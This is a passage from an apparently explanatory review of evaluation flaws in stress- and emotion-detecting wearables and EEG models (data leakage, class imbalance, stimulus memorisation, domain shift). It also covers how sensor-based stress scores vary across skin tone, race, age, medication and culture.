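Eighty-eight papers (87%) had at least one fault, and 46 had two or more. Where papers reported test accuracies for several versions of a model, the gap between the best and worst ranged from 0.24 to 49.7 percentage points. Some of the larger gaps must reflect real differences between methods, so the gaps show only how much accuracy could have been inflated.

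The 87% also depends on how the papers described their methods. Only eight linked to accessible code, so Khan and colleagues usually had to infer from the wording what the researchers had done, and they acknowledge making many judgement calls. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and the whole team settled disagreements. The work behind some of the 88 papers judged faulty may have been sound but badly described. The team also counted a step as free of faults if a paper never mentioned it, so some of the 13 apparently sound papers may have hidden faults. Because the sample covers one dataset and favours well-cited work, the figure shouldn't be taken as the error rate for stress wristbands or for papers published since.

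Even so, the faults were mostly visible in the text, and all these papers had passed peer review. Khan and colleagues blame reviewers who do not know enough about machine learning. Competition to publish probably contributes too. If published accuracies on DEAP are around 90%, a careful team that gets 60% appears to have failed and may struggle to publish.

Comparison tables can hide this problem by leaving out better results. Among 21 papers that did the same two-class task and compared their results with earlier work, only four listed a result better than their own, so most seemed to set a new record. Thirteen omitted at least three better results that had already appeared when they were submitted, counting only results in Khan and colleagues' sample.

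### When one label is more common

A model can be tested correctly and still do little better than a program that always gives the more common label. With a cutoff of 5, always outputting "high" is right for 58.9% of DEAP's arousal ratings. Khan and colleagues got 62.5% for arousal with properly ranked features, only 3.6 percentage points more.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by calculating the share of correct answers separately for each true label and averaging the shares:

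balanced accuracy = (share of true "high" cases found + share of true "low" cases found) / 2

A program that always outputs "high" finds all of the high cases and none of the low ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares, is 50%. Khan and colleagues' arousal model scores 54.2%, about four points higher. WESAD's three-way classifier correctly identifies 91.7% of baseline cases, 87.8% of stress cases and 34.9% of amusement cases. Its balanced accuracy is about 71%, while its ordinary accuracy is 81%.

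F1 scores protect against class imbalance less than researchers often assume. In WESAD, stress is fairly rare, so labeling every window "stress" gives a poor F1. But high arousal is common in DEAP, and a program that always outputs "high" has a precision of 58.9% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 0.74 over the whole dataset. Khan and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for this reason.

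Kukhilava and colleagues reviewed 216 papers on recognising emotion from EEG and found that 98.8% of experiments reported accuracy but only 21.9% reported any form of F1. They built EEGAIN, free software that runs models on six datasets with the same data splits and measures, and includes baseline programs that ignore the EEG.

A test by Kukhilava and colleagues on DEAP shows why the baseline matters. They ran a neural network called TSception on whole held-out trials. For arousal, it was 60.7% accurate, below the 62.7% achieved by a baseline that always gave the person's more common label. For valence, it was 59.3% accurate, against 50.3% for the baseline. TSception's developers had reported slightly higher accuracies, 63.8% for arousal and 62.3% for valence, and the other eight methods that Kukhilava and colleagues list for the same test all fall between 56% and 63%. These figures are far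 below the accuracies above 90% that appear after random splitting, but the valence result suggests that DEAP's EEG contains some information about what people felt.

### New people, familiar videos

Whole-trial tests within one person don't show whether a model works on anyone else. People's brain signals differ so much that a model can do well on the people it was trained on and badly on someone new. Researchers usually check for this with the leave-one-subject-out test, which Schmidt and colleagues used for WESAD.

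Kukhilava and colleagues found that 45.2% of experiments used some form of testing on people left out of training, while 35.7% trained and tested on the same person. The remaining 19.1% were described in too little detail to tell. Some tests on held-out people are also stricter than others. One study trained on 30 of DEAP's participants and tested on the other two, so a single unusual person could have changed its result substantially.

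Even in a strict version of the test, a model can score well by recognising which clip a person is watching instead of what they feel, a flaw that researchers overlooked for years. In SEED, every participant watches the same clips, and the clip alone determines the label. A model can therefore learn which pattern of brain activity goes with each clip. The pattern might be a response to a loud explosion at the twentieth second or a sudden cut from a dark scene to a bright one. A model that recognised these patterns in a new person could output each clip's label and would be right every time.

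Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested whether this happens, using SEED and a larger dataset called FACED, in which 123 people watched 28 clips chosen to produce nine emotional states. Papers now report accuracies as high as 97.7% on SEED for people the model was not trained on. Xu and Plataniotis tested three other published models, CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST, using their developers' released code.

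Each of these models has an encoder, which turns the EEG into a short list of numbers, and a classifier, which predicts the emotion from that list. Training pushes the encoder to produce similar numbers for different people watching the same clip. This is meant to remove differences between people, but it also rewards the encoder for recognising the clip.

Xu and Plataniotis first trained a simple classifier to identify the clip from the encoder's output. In new people, it was right six to fifteen times as often as chance. On SEED, it picked the right clip out of 15 in 40% to 44% of cases. If the encoders had captured only the emotion, the classifier could have narrowed the choice to the five clips with that label and been right 20% of the time, so the encoders had captured something about the individual clips.

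A further test led to the same conclusion without relying on the emotion labels. The researchers sorted the clips into arbitrary groups, each with one clip from every emotion, so knowing a clip's emotion did not help identify its group. When classifiers were tested on new people, their accuracy at identifying the group was 6 to 47 percentage points higher for clips used in training than for other clips.

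### New people and new videos

Recognising a clip is only a problem if the emotion classifier depends on it. To measure this dependence, Xu and Plataniotis held out a group of people and a group of clips, and trained the classifier on the remaining people watching the remaining clips. They then compared its accuracy for the held-out people on the training clips and on the held-out clips. The people and the amount of training were the same in both cases, so a fall in accuracy on the held-out clips should come from the clips being new.

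But the test was also flawed, because the released code for all three models selects the best checkpoint using the held-out data, which lets luck inflate their scores. The joint test has fewer held-out recordings than the ordinary one, and luck has a larger effect in small samples, so the inflation would partly hide any fall in accuracy.

The researchers estimated the effect by shuffling the emotion labels in the training data, so that the classifier had nothing real to learn, and running everything again. They then subtracted one result from the other:

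corrected loss = loss with real labels − loss with shuffled labels

The table gives the balanced accuracies for telling positive from negative clips in FACED, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Familiar clips, real labels | New clips, real labels | Familiar clips, shuffled labels | New clips, shuffled labels | Corrected loss (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 55.3% | 61.7% | 17.9 |
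| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 55.4% | 58.4% | 5.4 |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% | 60.1% | 26.1 |

DAEST lost about 21 points on new clips with the real labels. With shuffled labels it gained about five points, which can only be an effect of the procedure, so the corrected loss is about 26 points. This correction assumes that picking a lucky checkpoint adds the same amount whether or not the labels contain real information, but a model that has learned something real may gain less from it.

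On new clips, CLISA scored slightly lower with real labels than with shuffled ones, and DAEST scored less than one point higher, so there was little sign that either had learned anything about emotion that carried over to those clips. MSHCL scored about 16 points higher with real labels, so the results don't rule out the whole approach. However, that advantage might come from something other than emotion that the pleasant clips have in common, such as brighter pictures or livelier music.

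Across all the comparisons, the corrected losses ranged from 2 to 44 points. CLISA and DAEST each lost about 12 points on SEED. Xu and Plataniotis left MSHCL out of the SEED comparison because it reached only 48% when they used its own test procedure, compared with 89.3% in the original paper. They consider the losses a lower limit because they held clips out only when training the classifier, and the encoders had already been trained on every clip.

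The 44-point loss, for DAEST with all nine emotions in FACED, should be interpreted more cautiously. FACED has only about three clips per emotion, and each joint test covered only the three emotions from which the researchers had removed training clips. The classifier therefore had fewer training examples of the emotions it had to recognise than of the others. Shuffling the labels corrects for the resulting bias towards the other emotions, but it doesn't make up for the missing examples.

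Xu and Plataniotis attribute the losses to memorisation. The models may instead have detected emotional responses that were specific to each clip. Fear of a spider and fear of a gunman may look different in the brain, as Barrett's theory implies, and a model that learned from one might not recognise the other. Either way, accuracy on familiar clips, such as the 15 in SEED, doesn't apply to new clips or to someone wearing an EEG headset at work.

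This shortcut works differently on DEAP, because its labels come from each viewer's own ratings. The same music video can be "high valence" for one person and "low valence" for another, so the video alone does not determine the label. Recognising the video can still help when viewers tend to agree. If 70% of people rate a video as pleasant, a model that recognises it and always outputs "high" will be right for about 70% of new viewers. Within one person's data, each video has a single rating, so the video does determine the label, as in SEED. This is why splitting windows at random inflates DEAP's results so badly, and why holding out whole trials prevents the inflation.

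Xu and Plataniotis recommend reporting results on both kinds of dataset. Their procedure, which holds out films as well as people, comes from earlier work on AMIGOS, a dataset of people watching film clips. It requires several films or tasks for each state, which many stress datasets lack. WESAD, for example, contains only one stress session per person, so its leave-one-subject-out accuracy measures how well a model performs on new people doing a task it was trained on.

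### A smart ring reported as 92% accurate

A ring that made the news in November 2026 is a useful case for the ladder of tests. *The ultimate mood ring senses your stress before you* (McRae, 2026) gave it a headline accuracy of 92%. Md Farhad Hassan and Yasser Khan at the University of Southern California led the ring's development, and the original paper appeared in *Science Advances*.

The ring measures sweating with light instead of electrodes. According to Optics & Photonics News' *Detecting Human Stress with Light* (2026), one infrared LED emits a wavelength sensitive to the water in sweat, and a second provides a reference. The same optics measure the pulse. A neural network small enough to run inside the ring combines the signals and classifies the wearer as stressed or not.

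Only six people took part in the short tests, and two wore the ring for 12 hours. According to the Russian journalist Вильтовский in *В США создали умное кольцо, которое определяет уровень стресса с помощью света*, the ring distinguished stress from relaxation in the six volunteers 92.3% of the time, against 77.95% for a conventional electrode sensor. When the researchers added exercise and sweating from heat, the ring's accuracy rose to 100% and the conventional sensor's fell to 74.58%. After 12 hours on two people, accuracy was 79.55% for the ring and 57.35% for the conventional sensor.

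Neither Optics & Photonics News nor Вильтовский reports which people, sessions or windows the team held out for testing, and the meaning of the 92% figure depends on this. If the team drew the test windows at random from the same recordings as the training windows, the network may have done what Khan and colleagues' classifier did with the watermelon. If the team trained on five people and tested on the sixth, the result is more meaningful, but it still comes from a familiar set of tasks.

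Six people are also very few, however many windows each of them provides. If a ring failed completely for 39% of the population, a random sample of six people would still have about a 5% chance of including no failures. The perfect score in the harder test is another reason for caution, because adding exercise and heat should make stress harder to recognise. The rise from 92% to 100% is probably partly due to the small sample or to differences between the tests.

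The comparison with the conventional sensor may be sounder than the 92% figure, because a flawed split would tend to inflate the accuracy of both sensors. But the ring also measures pulse, movement and temperature. If the conventional sensor supplied only skin conductance, these extra signals could explain the ring's higher accuracy, and the new way of measuring sweat might have contributed little.

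The evidence that light can track sweating is more direct, and it doesn't depend on how the data were split for a stress classifier. According to Вильтовский, the optical signal matched that of a commercial gel sensor about 86% of the time on average in four participants. The team now plans a year-long study of 40 people in offices, which would be enough to properly test a classifier on people left out of its training. If the participants face different kinds of stress over the year, the researchers could also leave some of those kinds out of training and test on them.

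## How models perform on new datasets, devices and settings

A stress-detection model that works on new people in the same experiment may fail outside it, where people wear different devices, face other kinds of stress and move around more. Domain shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives.

*A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data* (Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) combined wearable electrodermal activity recordings from 29 public datasets. High skin conductance readings were more common in datasets where laboratories had induced stress or emotion, while datasets on real-world stress had more readings close to zero. Suppose a model learns from laboratory data that a reading above 4 microsiemens usually means stress. Someone with drier skin could have a heated argument and still not exceed 3 all day, so the model would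 classify the whole day as calm.

### Nineteen datasets in one benchmark

Singh and colleagues designed FEEL to measure how much results depend on the dataset. They ran 16 models on 19 datasets. The models used EDA, PPG or both to classify arousal as high or low and valence as positive or negative. The researchers evaluated most of the models with the leave-one-subject-out test. The exceptions were models pretrained to match signals from 37 other people with written descriptions of emotions. Singh and colleagues adapted these to each dataset using some of the data from half the participants, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

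The table shows the best F1 any model reached with both signals. For comparison, the last column gives the F1 of a program that always outputs "high arousal" or "negative valence", calculated from the paper's sample counts.

| Dataset | Activity | Scale | Best F1 | Always the same label |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| WESAD | Speech, arithmetic, clips, meditation | Arousal | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| UBFC-Phys | Speech, arithmetic | Arousal | 0.41 | 0.47 |
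| CASE | Watching videos | Arousal | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| ForDigitStress | Online job interview | Arousal | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| WESAD | As above | Valence | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Dapper | Daily life | Valence | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| VERBIO | Public speaking | Valence | 0.34 | 0.36 |

In both Dapper and VERBIO, the best model for detecting valence did about as well as always answering "negative". Because 90% of Dapper's samples are negative, compared with 22% of VERBIO's, valence looks easy to detect in Dapper and almost impossible in VERBIO. WESAD has equal numbers of each label, so label imbalance can't explain its high scores.

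Singh and colleagues don't state which class their F1 scores refer to, so the last column depends on an assumption. If the scores average both classes, the high ones are more impressive than they look here. However, one result supports the assumption. A pretrained model with no further training was the best at classifying valence from EDA in eight datasets, but in six of them its F1 was within 0.02 of the score for always answering "negative", so it may have given that answer almost every time.

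The rules for converting each dataset's labels to valence and arousal also differ. Sitting at rest counts as negative valence in WESAD, because participants might have been anxious about what was coming, but as positive valence in UBFC-Phys. In the ScientISST MOVE dataset, running and jumping count as high arousal, so a model can do well by detecting exercise. Stress counts as high arousal in a dataset of hospital nurses. In ADARP, a dataset of people with alcohol use disorder, it counts as low arousal because Singh and colleagues wanted to balance the classes.

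In UBFC-Phys, at least one set of labels must differ from the paper's description. The paper describes rest as low arousal and positive valence, and both tasks as high arousal and negative valence. The two scales should therefore split the recordings identically and give similar F1 scores. But the best F1 is 0.41 for arousal and 0.72 for valence, and the paper reports 208 high-arousal samples and 344 negative ones. So the contrast with WESAD, which used a similar speech and arithmetic test and the same wristband, may have little to do with the people or their sensors.

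Each best F1 is also the highest of many test results, which favours lucky models, especially in small datasets. ADARP has only 17 samples.

Results can differ greatly even on one dataset. Hagos and Aryal compared wrist and chest sensors and report accuracies of 92% for arousal and 90% for valence on EmoWear, in which 48 people watched video clips. The best F1 scores on EmoWear in FEEL with both signals were 0.67 for arousal and 0.77 for valence. Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, and Hagos and Aryal also had data from chest sensors. However, some of their figures are hard to reconcile. Two of their tables report different accuracies, 91% and 98%, for the same type of neural network on WESAD's wrist signals. They also describe their margins as the spread across all test participants, but the margin for a random forest on EmoWear is about 0.1 percentage points, far smaller than the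 normal variation among 48 people.

They also reached 99% on WESAD with wrist and chest sensors combined. They tested each dataset separately, so this isn't evidence of transfer between datasets. They also warn that the models may have picked up differences in posture or activity between WESAD's conditions.

### Moving between settings, devices and labels

Singh and colleagues trained models on one group of datasets and tested them on another. The table gives the best F1 score for any choice of signals. The figure in brackets is again the score for always giving the same label, calculated on the test group's pooled samples.

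| Trained on | Tested on | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Daily life | Laboratory | 0.72 (0.64) | 0.79 (0.69) |
| Laboratory | Daily life | 0.72 (0.84) | 0.76 (0.83) |
| Empatica E4 | Laboratory devices | 0.58 (0.67) | 0.62 (0.64) |
| Laboratory devices | Empatica E4 | 0.68 (0.68) | 0.73 (0.71) |
| Stimulus labels | Self-reports | 0.63 (0.72) | 0.59 (0.76) |
| Self-reports | Stimulus labels | 0.62 (0.67) | 0.63 (0.65) |

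Only the models trained on daily life and tested in the laboratory clearly beat the simple program on both scales. Testing laboratory-trained models in daily life matters more for a product developed in a laboratory, and those models had an F1 of 0.76, lower than the program's 0.83. Saha, Xu and colleagues (2025) also note in *Pulse-PPG* that earlier stress models with high laboratory accuracy did not generalise to daily life.

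Models trained on stimulus labels reached only 0.63 for arousal and 0.59 for valence when tested against self-reports. Singh and colleagues suggest that stimulus labels don't capture how individuals respond. This fits evidence that people often don't feel what a film is meant to make them feel.

The researchers think models transferred better from laboratory devices to the E4 because laboratory equipment records cleaner signals. That is plausible, but the four datasets in the laboratory-device group also have their own tasks, including a memory test and a job interview, which could affect transfer too. To measure the effect of the device, researchers would need people to wear both devices during the same task.

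### The odd result for daily life

Models trained on daily-life data scored up to 0.79 on laboratory datasets but at most 0.49 on other daily-life datasets. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the variability of real-world data. Their four daily-life datasets are varied, covering nurses during the pandemic, people at university lectures, people with alcohol use disorder, and volunteers who wore a custom wristband for five days.

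But the comparison is uneven. For transfer to the laboratory, Singh and colleagues report the best of several classical models and every version of the pretrained ones. Within the daily-life group, they tried only a random forest and a simple neural network. The 0.79 came from a pretrained model, which might have done equally well on daily life if they had tested it there.

The two kinds of score may not be comparable. Singh and colleagues say they tested transfer within a group by holding out one dataset and training on the rest. ForDigitStress is the only dataset with expert labels, so holding it out leaves no datasets in its group to train on, yet the paper reports a within-group result for it. On that dataset, a random forest using PPG scored 0.28 for arousal, compared with 0.99 in the main benchmark. The procedure or the measure must have differed between the two tests.

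Low within-group scores also appear where real-world variety can't explain them. Laboratory-trained models scored at most 0.54 on other laboratory datasets but reached 0.76 on daily-life data, and the valence tests by age and sex show the same pattern. The 0.49 score is therefore poor evidence that daily-life data are bad for training models to be used in daily life. A fair test would use the same models and the same measure for every pairing of training and test data.

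### Adjusting a model to its wearer

Rescaling each person's readings to their own range can reduce differences between people. Singh and colleagues did this in FEEL, setting each person's lowest value of a feature to 0 and their highest to 1. This method needs no labels, but it needs a recording that covers the person's range. FEEL used the test person's own recording, which a new watch would not have. If the owner's first day with the watch is quiet, rescaling would set that day's highest value to 1 even if the owner was only mildly excited.

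Alchieri and colleagues say this kind of rescaling significantly improves accuracy in laboratory studies, but they don't give a figure. They chose not to use it because people's signals change over time, so a fixed calibration goes out of date.

A developer can also adapt the model itself. Simon and Chetouani (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*, compared several ways of doing this on WESAD's wristband data. They started with a neural network trained on the 14 people other than the wearer, with each person's signals already rescaled. Their own method finds the 16 windows in the wearer's unlabelled recording that are most similar to the current one and uses them to adjust the network's output. They compared it with further training on a few of the wearer's labelled windows.

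| Data from the wearer | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Rescaling only | 84.0% |
| Unlabelled recording | 87.9% |
| About 8 labelled windows | 88.1% |
| About 40 labelled windows | 96.2% |

The unlabelled method helped about 71% of people. It was nearly as accurate (87.3%) when it could search only the wearer's earlier windows and other people's windows. With other people's windows alone, accuracy fell to 78.9%, so the wearer's data mattered.

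The jump to 96.2% came with only 40 labels, but the windows overlap because each lasts 60 seconds and a new one starts every three seconds. A person's whole session supplies only about 736 windows, so if Simon and Chetouani picked the 40 at random, more than four in five of the remaining windows would share some data with a labelled one. Such overlap is a form of data leakage, and it makes the result more relevant to filling gaps in a session than to recognising stress on another day.

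An earlier study, *A Comparison of Personalized and Generalized Approaches to Emotion Recognition* (Li, 2024), had a milder form of the same weakness. Li trained a separate network for each person in WESAD on the first 70% of their data for each state and tested it on the last 15%. Accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 67.7% for a network trained on other people. But WESAD has only one stress session per person, so each personal network was trained on the beginning of a stress session and tested on the end of the same one. The general network was also a weak baseline, since Schmidt and colleagues had already reached about 80% on new people.

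Training a model on someone's earlier data doesn't always make it more accurate for that person. Alchieri and colleagues tested some models on entirely new people, and also on the last third of people's recordings after training on the first two-thirds. For telling sleep from waking, balanced accuracy was 0.75 for new people and 0.70 for people in the training data in one dataset, and 0.72 and 0.73 in another. For spotting faulty electrodermal activity (EDA) signals, having earlier data from the same people seemed to help, with balanced accuracy rising from 0.69 to 0.74. The two tests used different recordings, so the comparison isn't exact. The models were also trained on everyone's pooled data, and a model built around one person might gain more.

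A convincing trial of personal calibration would collect labels on some days and test on later days with different causes of stress. It would also show how many labels people are willing to give. For someone who is rarely stressed, collecting even eight examples could take weeks.

### Pretraining on large sensor collections

Emotion labels are scarce, but a model can first be pretrained on unlabelled recordings, which are plentiful, to learn the general structure of a signal. Alchieri and colleagues pretrained a model called UME on about 20,700 hours of EDA from 436 people, all wearing the Empatica E4. They made two altered copies of each minute of signal, for example by imitating a loose sensor, and trained the model to represent the two copies similarly and other minutes differently. To do this well, the model must learn to ignore some of the disturbances that a wristband produces.

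They then trained a simple classifier on UME's output for tasks in nine other datasets. It beat basic features, such as the average and range of the signal, in 14 of 15 comparisons. Features that experts had designed for EDA were harder to beat. The table shows balanced accuracy on new people, where guessing gives about 50%. Fine-tuning means training UME further on the task's labelled data.

| Task | Expert features | UME | UME after fine-tuning |
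|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High or low arousal (WESAD, self-report) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Mental effort or relaxation (USILaughs) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Stress or calm (HHISS) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| High or low arousal (AMIGOS, different device) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The AMIGOS result is encouraging because UME had never been trained on data from that device. Across two devices new to the model, UME beat both sets of hand-designed features in four of five comparisons. But Alchieri and colleagues acknowledge that the people and tasks changed along with the devices, so the effect of the device remains unclear.

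For stress in HHISS, a model pretrained on 20,700 hours of data did worse than the expert features. Alchieri and colleagues also exclude from their main results the tasks on which no method clearly beat guessing, including valence in new WESAD participants. In FEEL, the best F1 for valence on WESAD was 0.98. FEEL took its labels from the experimental conditions, rescaled each person's features and added PPG, whereas Alchieri and colleagues used self-reports and unscaled EDA. Predicting which part of the experiment a person is in seems to be far easier than predicting how pleasant they say it was.

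Alchieri and colleagues suspect that these results are close to the limit of what models can infer about such states from EDA, given noisy signals and labels. If so, a larger model won't help much, though adding other signals or information about the situation might.

Saha and colleagues similarly pretrained a model on more than 822,000 four-minute pulse recordings (PPG) from 120 people over 100 days of ordinary life, and deliberately left in the noise. It outperformed an open model pretrained on clinical recordings in 10 of 11 tasks across five datasets. Pretraining on daily-life data also worked better than pretraining on clinical data for many laboratory tasks. This is better evidence than FEEL's that noisy data can be useful for training, although the tasks also included estimating heart rate and blood pressure, which are much easier to define than stress.

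### Why personalised scores can't rank people

Suppose a wristband turns skin conductance into a personal score:

personal score = 100 × (reading − own lowest) / (own highest − own lowest)

During calibration, Maya's readings ranged from 1 to 5 microsiemens, and Tom's from 2 to 18. Today Maya's reading is 4, which gives her a score of 75, and Tom's is 10, which gives him 50. The score may be useful to Maya, because she can see from it that she is sweating more than she usually does at her desk.

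Their manager can't tell from these numbers whether Maya or Tom is more stressed. Tom has the higher reading, but he may simply sweat more. Maya has the higher score, but each score depends on what happened during that person's calibration. If Maya's highest reading came from a tedious tax form and Tom's from a near miss on the motorway, Tom's 50 could mean more stress than Maya's 75. If Tom was under severe strain throughout the calibration period, that strain has become his normal range and his score won't show it.

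Scores from models fine-tuned on each person's labels are also hard to compare between people, though the problem is less obvious. Li's 15 networks each learned their own rule, so an 80% probability of stress from one may not mean the same as 80% from another, even if both are highly accurate for the people whose labels they were tuned on. If an employer had all its staff calibrate their models on the same mock interview, equal scores still wouldn't mean equal stress, because some people find interviews terrifying and others enjoy them.

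## How scores transfer across cultures and population groups

An employer could try to avoid the problems of personal calibration by using the same model and cutoff for everyone. That works only if the scores have measurement invariance, meaning that people in the same state get the same expected score regardless of group.

A stress score can transfer poorly between groups because of the sensor, the body or the meaning of the emotion. A watch might measure the pulse less accurately through dark skin. Even if it measures sweating accurately, some people might sweat less than others who are equally stressed. Or two groups' bodies might respond alike, but people in one group might use the word "stressed" for something milder, or find different situations stressful. These causes need different remedies. For example, better optics could fix the pulse readings but wouldn't correct for differences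 in sweating.

### What a common cutoff assumes

A simple model of a score separates the ways in which groups can differ:

score = intercept + loading × state + error

The intercept is the expected score when the state is zero, and the loading is how much the score rises for each extra unit of the state. The error is random and averages zero.

Suppose stress runs from 0 to 10 and the loading is 5 for everyone, but the intercept is 30 in group A and 20 in group B. An employer flags anyone who scores 60 or more. Someone in group A reaches that score at a stress level of 6, and someone in group B only at 8. The table tracks one person from each group, leaving out random error.

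| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score at rest (stress 2) | 40 | 30 |
| Score in a tense meeting (stress 7) | 65 | 55 |
| Flagged at 60? | Yes | No |
| Change from rest | 25 | 25 |

Both people are equally stressed in the meeting, but the employer flags only one of them. A score based on change from rest would treat them alike, because subtracting the resting score removes the intercept. It would not remove a difference in loading: if the loading in group B were 4, the score of the person in that group would rise from 28 to 48, a change of 20 instead of 25.

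Average scores can't show whether a measure is invariant. If group B scores lower on average, its members may be less stressed, or the measure may give them lower scores at the same level of stress (a lower intercept). With a questionnaire, researchers can check whether one question works differently from the others in a particular group. Researchers would need other evidence of how stressed people were to do the same for a wristband, and that evidence might also mean different things in different groups.

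### Skin tone, hair and sensor errors

Most watches measure the pulse with green light. The skin pigment melanin absorbs this light, so darker skin reflects less of it to the sensor, which could make the pulse harder to separate from noise. Bent and colleagues cite earlier research in which heart rates were inaccurate up to 15% more often in dark skin. To test this, they recruited 53 participants, divided about equally among the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from very pale to very dark.

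Skin tone had no significant relationship with errors in measured heart rate (p = 0.63). At rest, the average error was largest for the darkest skin type, at 10.6 beats a minute, but smallest for the second darkest, at 8.6. Skin tone also made no significant difference to the amount of missing data or the accuracy of heart rate variability measurements.

These null results are reassuring, but the study had only about nine people of each skin type, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The effect of skin tone also varied significantly between devices, and Bent and colleagues traced this variation to one device, the Biovotion Everion. During activity, five of the six devices overestimated heart rate most in one of the two darkest groups. The same people wore all six devices, so a few unusual participants could have caused this pattern. Still, the pattern is a good reason to test each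 device separately.

The Fitzpatrick scale may also hide a real effect, because it was designed to classify how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The version in *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* asks about eye colour and deliberate sun exposure as well as skin colour, so people with different amounts of melanin can end up in the same category. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, describe earlier findings as mixed and note that none of the earlier studies measured melanin. Their own study used a colorimeter to measure the pigmentation of 28 adults directly. In May 2026, Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, still called the accuracy of wearables across skin tones uncertain.

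Hair is the more obvious obstacle for EEG. Thick, tightly curled or braided hair can hold electrodes away from the scalp, which weakens the signal and adds noise. Gel helps, but the short, dry electrodes on some headsets may not reach the skin at all. Engineers have designed clips that fit between cornrows and press the electrodes against the scalp, so this is partly a problem of equipment design.

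Researchers can't easily tell how much hair type affects the accuracy of emotion models. The five public datasets in the audit described earlier don't report electrode contact, so if a model did worse on people with curly hair, researchers couldn't check whether poor contact was the reason. Some people may also be missing from the data because nobody could get a usable recording from them.

### Differences in bodily responses

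Even a perfect sensor can give misleading scores if equally stressed people have different bodily readings. In *Structural inequities contribute to racial/ethnic differences in neurophysiological tone*, Harnett, Fani and colleagues (2023) studied 283 people recruited from US emergency departments after traumas such as car crashes and assaults. About two weeks later, participants learned that a blue square on a screen came with a blast of air to the throat and that a purple triangle did not.

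Black participants' baseline skin conductance was 0.69 standard deviations lower than White participants'. Harnett and colleagues found no significant group difference in brief skin responses during the threat task, although they had expected weaker responses to threat in the minority groups.

A score based on the level of skin conductance could therefore mislead an employer. Suppose that the readings follow bell curves of equal width and that Black and White employees are equally stressed. A cutoff that flags the top 10% of White employees as stressed would flag only about 2.4% of Black employees. If a drowsiness detector instead flagged low skin conductance, a cutoff that flagged 10% of White drivers would flag about 28% of Black drivers. The same difference in baseline could thus leave stressed Black employees without help and expose Black drivers to unjustified restrictions, and discrimination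 law may apply.

A score based on change would avoid this if the groups respond equally to threat, but the evidence that they do is fairly weak. Skin responses to the square were only slightly larger than those to the triangle (d = 0.23), which left little room for the groups to differ. Harnett and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which Black participants had smaller skin responses.

The cause of the baseline difference in skin conductance is unclear. The paper's title mentions structural inequities, and measures of these, such as neighbourhood deprivation and income, helped explain why Black participants also had a weaker baseline startle reflex, but not why their skin conductance was lower (p = 0.72 for the indirect effect). The lower skin conductance might come from differences in the skin, the nervous system or actual arousal after trauma. If Black participants were calmer at rest,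 their lower readings would be correct.

Grey, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse Childhood Experiences Underlie Race‐Related Differences in Neural Reactivity to Stress*, measured reported stress and bodily responses in the same 201 Black and 100 White people, aged 17 to 23, from around Birmingham, Alabama. Participants did arithmetic with plenty of time and recorded praise, then did it again with criticism and a time limit that adjusted so that they got about half the answers wrong.

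Heart rate rose by 4.1 beats a minute in Black participants and 6.8 in White participants. Reported stress also rose less in Black participants, by 9.0 points against 13.7 on a scale from 8 to 40. The rise in heart rate per point of reported stress was therefore similar, at 0.46 beats a minute for Black participants and 0.50 for White participants. This suggests that the heart-rate difference may largely reflect a real difference in stress, rather than heart rate underestimating stress in Black people. The check is rough because only 174 people had usable heart-rate data and the two groups may have used the rating scale differently.

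The rise in skin conductance under stress, by contrast, did not differ significantly between the groups, although their reported stress did. A heart-rate model trained on these data could therefore rate White participants as more stressed, while a skin-conductance model might show no difference.

The skin data were unusable for 27% of Black participants, compared with 15% of White participants (p = 0.017). In most cases the signal was too weak relative to the noise. Excluding these people, as studies often do with non-responders, would therefore remove a larger share of Black participants.

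### Age, illness and medication

Medicine has established some physical differences between groups, even where nobody has measured their effect on a stress classifier. HRV usually falls with age. If a watch treats low HRV as a sign of stress without adjusting for age, a calm 70-year-old can get the same score as a stressed 25-year-old. During menopause, a hot flush can cause a sharp rise in skin conductance, which researchers use to detect flushes. A stress detector could easily misclassify that rise as a stress response.

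Drugs and heart conditions can affect the intercept, the loading or both. Beta-blockers slow the heart and limit how much it speeds up under stress, so both the level and the change may be misleadingly low. The irregular gaps between heartbeats in atrial fibrillation can produce a high HRV even in someone who is very distressed. Drugs that block the chemical signal to the sweat glands, such as some treatments for an overactive bladder, can make skin conductance nearly useless.

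Some studies report stronger bodily responses to stress in autistic people, and others report weaker or typical ones, so a developer can't correct for autism by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Testing the system with autistic people and calibrating it to each of them would be safer. Autistic people are also more likely to have alexithymia, the difficulty with naming feelings described earlier, so their self-report labels may contain more errors.

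Studies often exclude the people whose data could reveal these problems. Grey and colleagues excluded anyone taking beta-blockers, stimulants, antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or a common type of antidepressant. This is sensible in a brain-imaging study, where the drugs would complicate the results, but a workplace stress detector will have users who take these drugs.

### Studies across cultures

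Culture could affect a score through the body's response or through what people say they feel. Robert Levenson, Paul Ekman and colleagues compared the two in a 1992 study of the Minangkabau, a matrilineal Muslim society in West Sumatra, Indonesia, that discourages public displays of negative emotion. They told 46 Minangkabau men which facial muscles to contract, producing the expressions associated with anger, fear, sadness, disgust and happiness. They compared the men's bodily responses with those of 62 Americans.

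The differences in autonomic activity between the five facial expressions were similar in the Americans and the Minangkabau men, but the Americans were more likely to report feeling the emotion that matched the expression. If both results are right, a model trained on the Americans' self-reports would detect the same bodily pattern in Minangkabau men but too often label it "anger" when they reported no anger.

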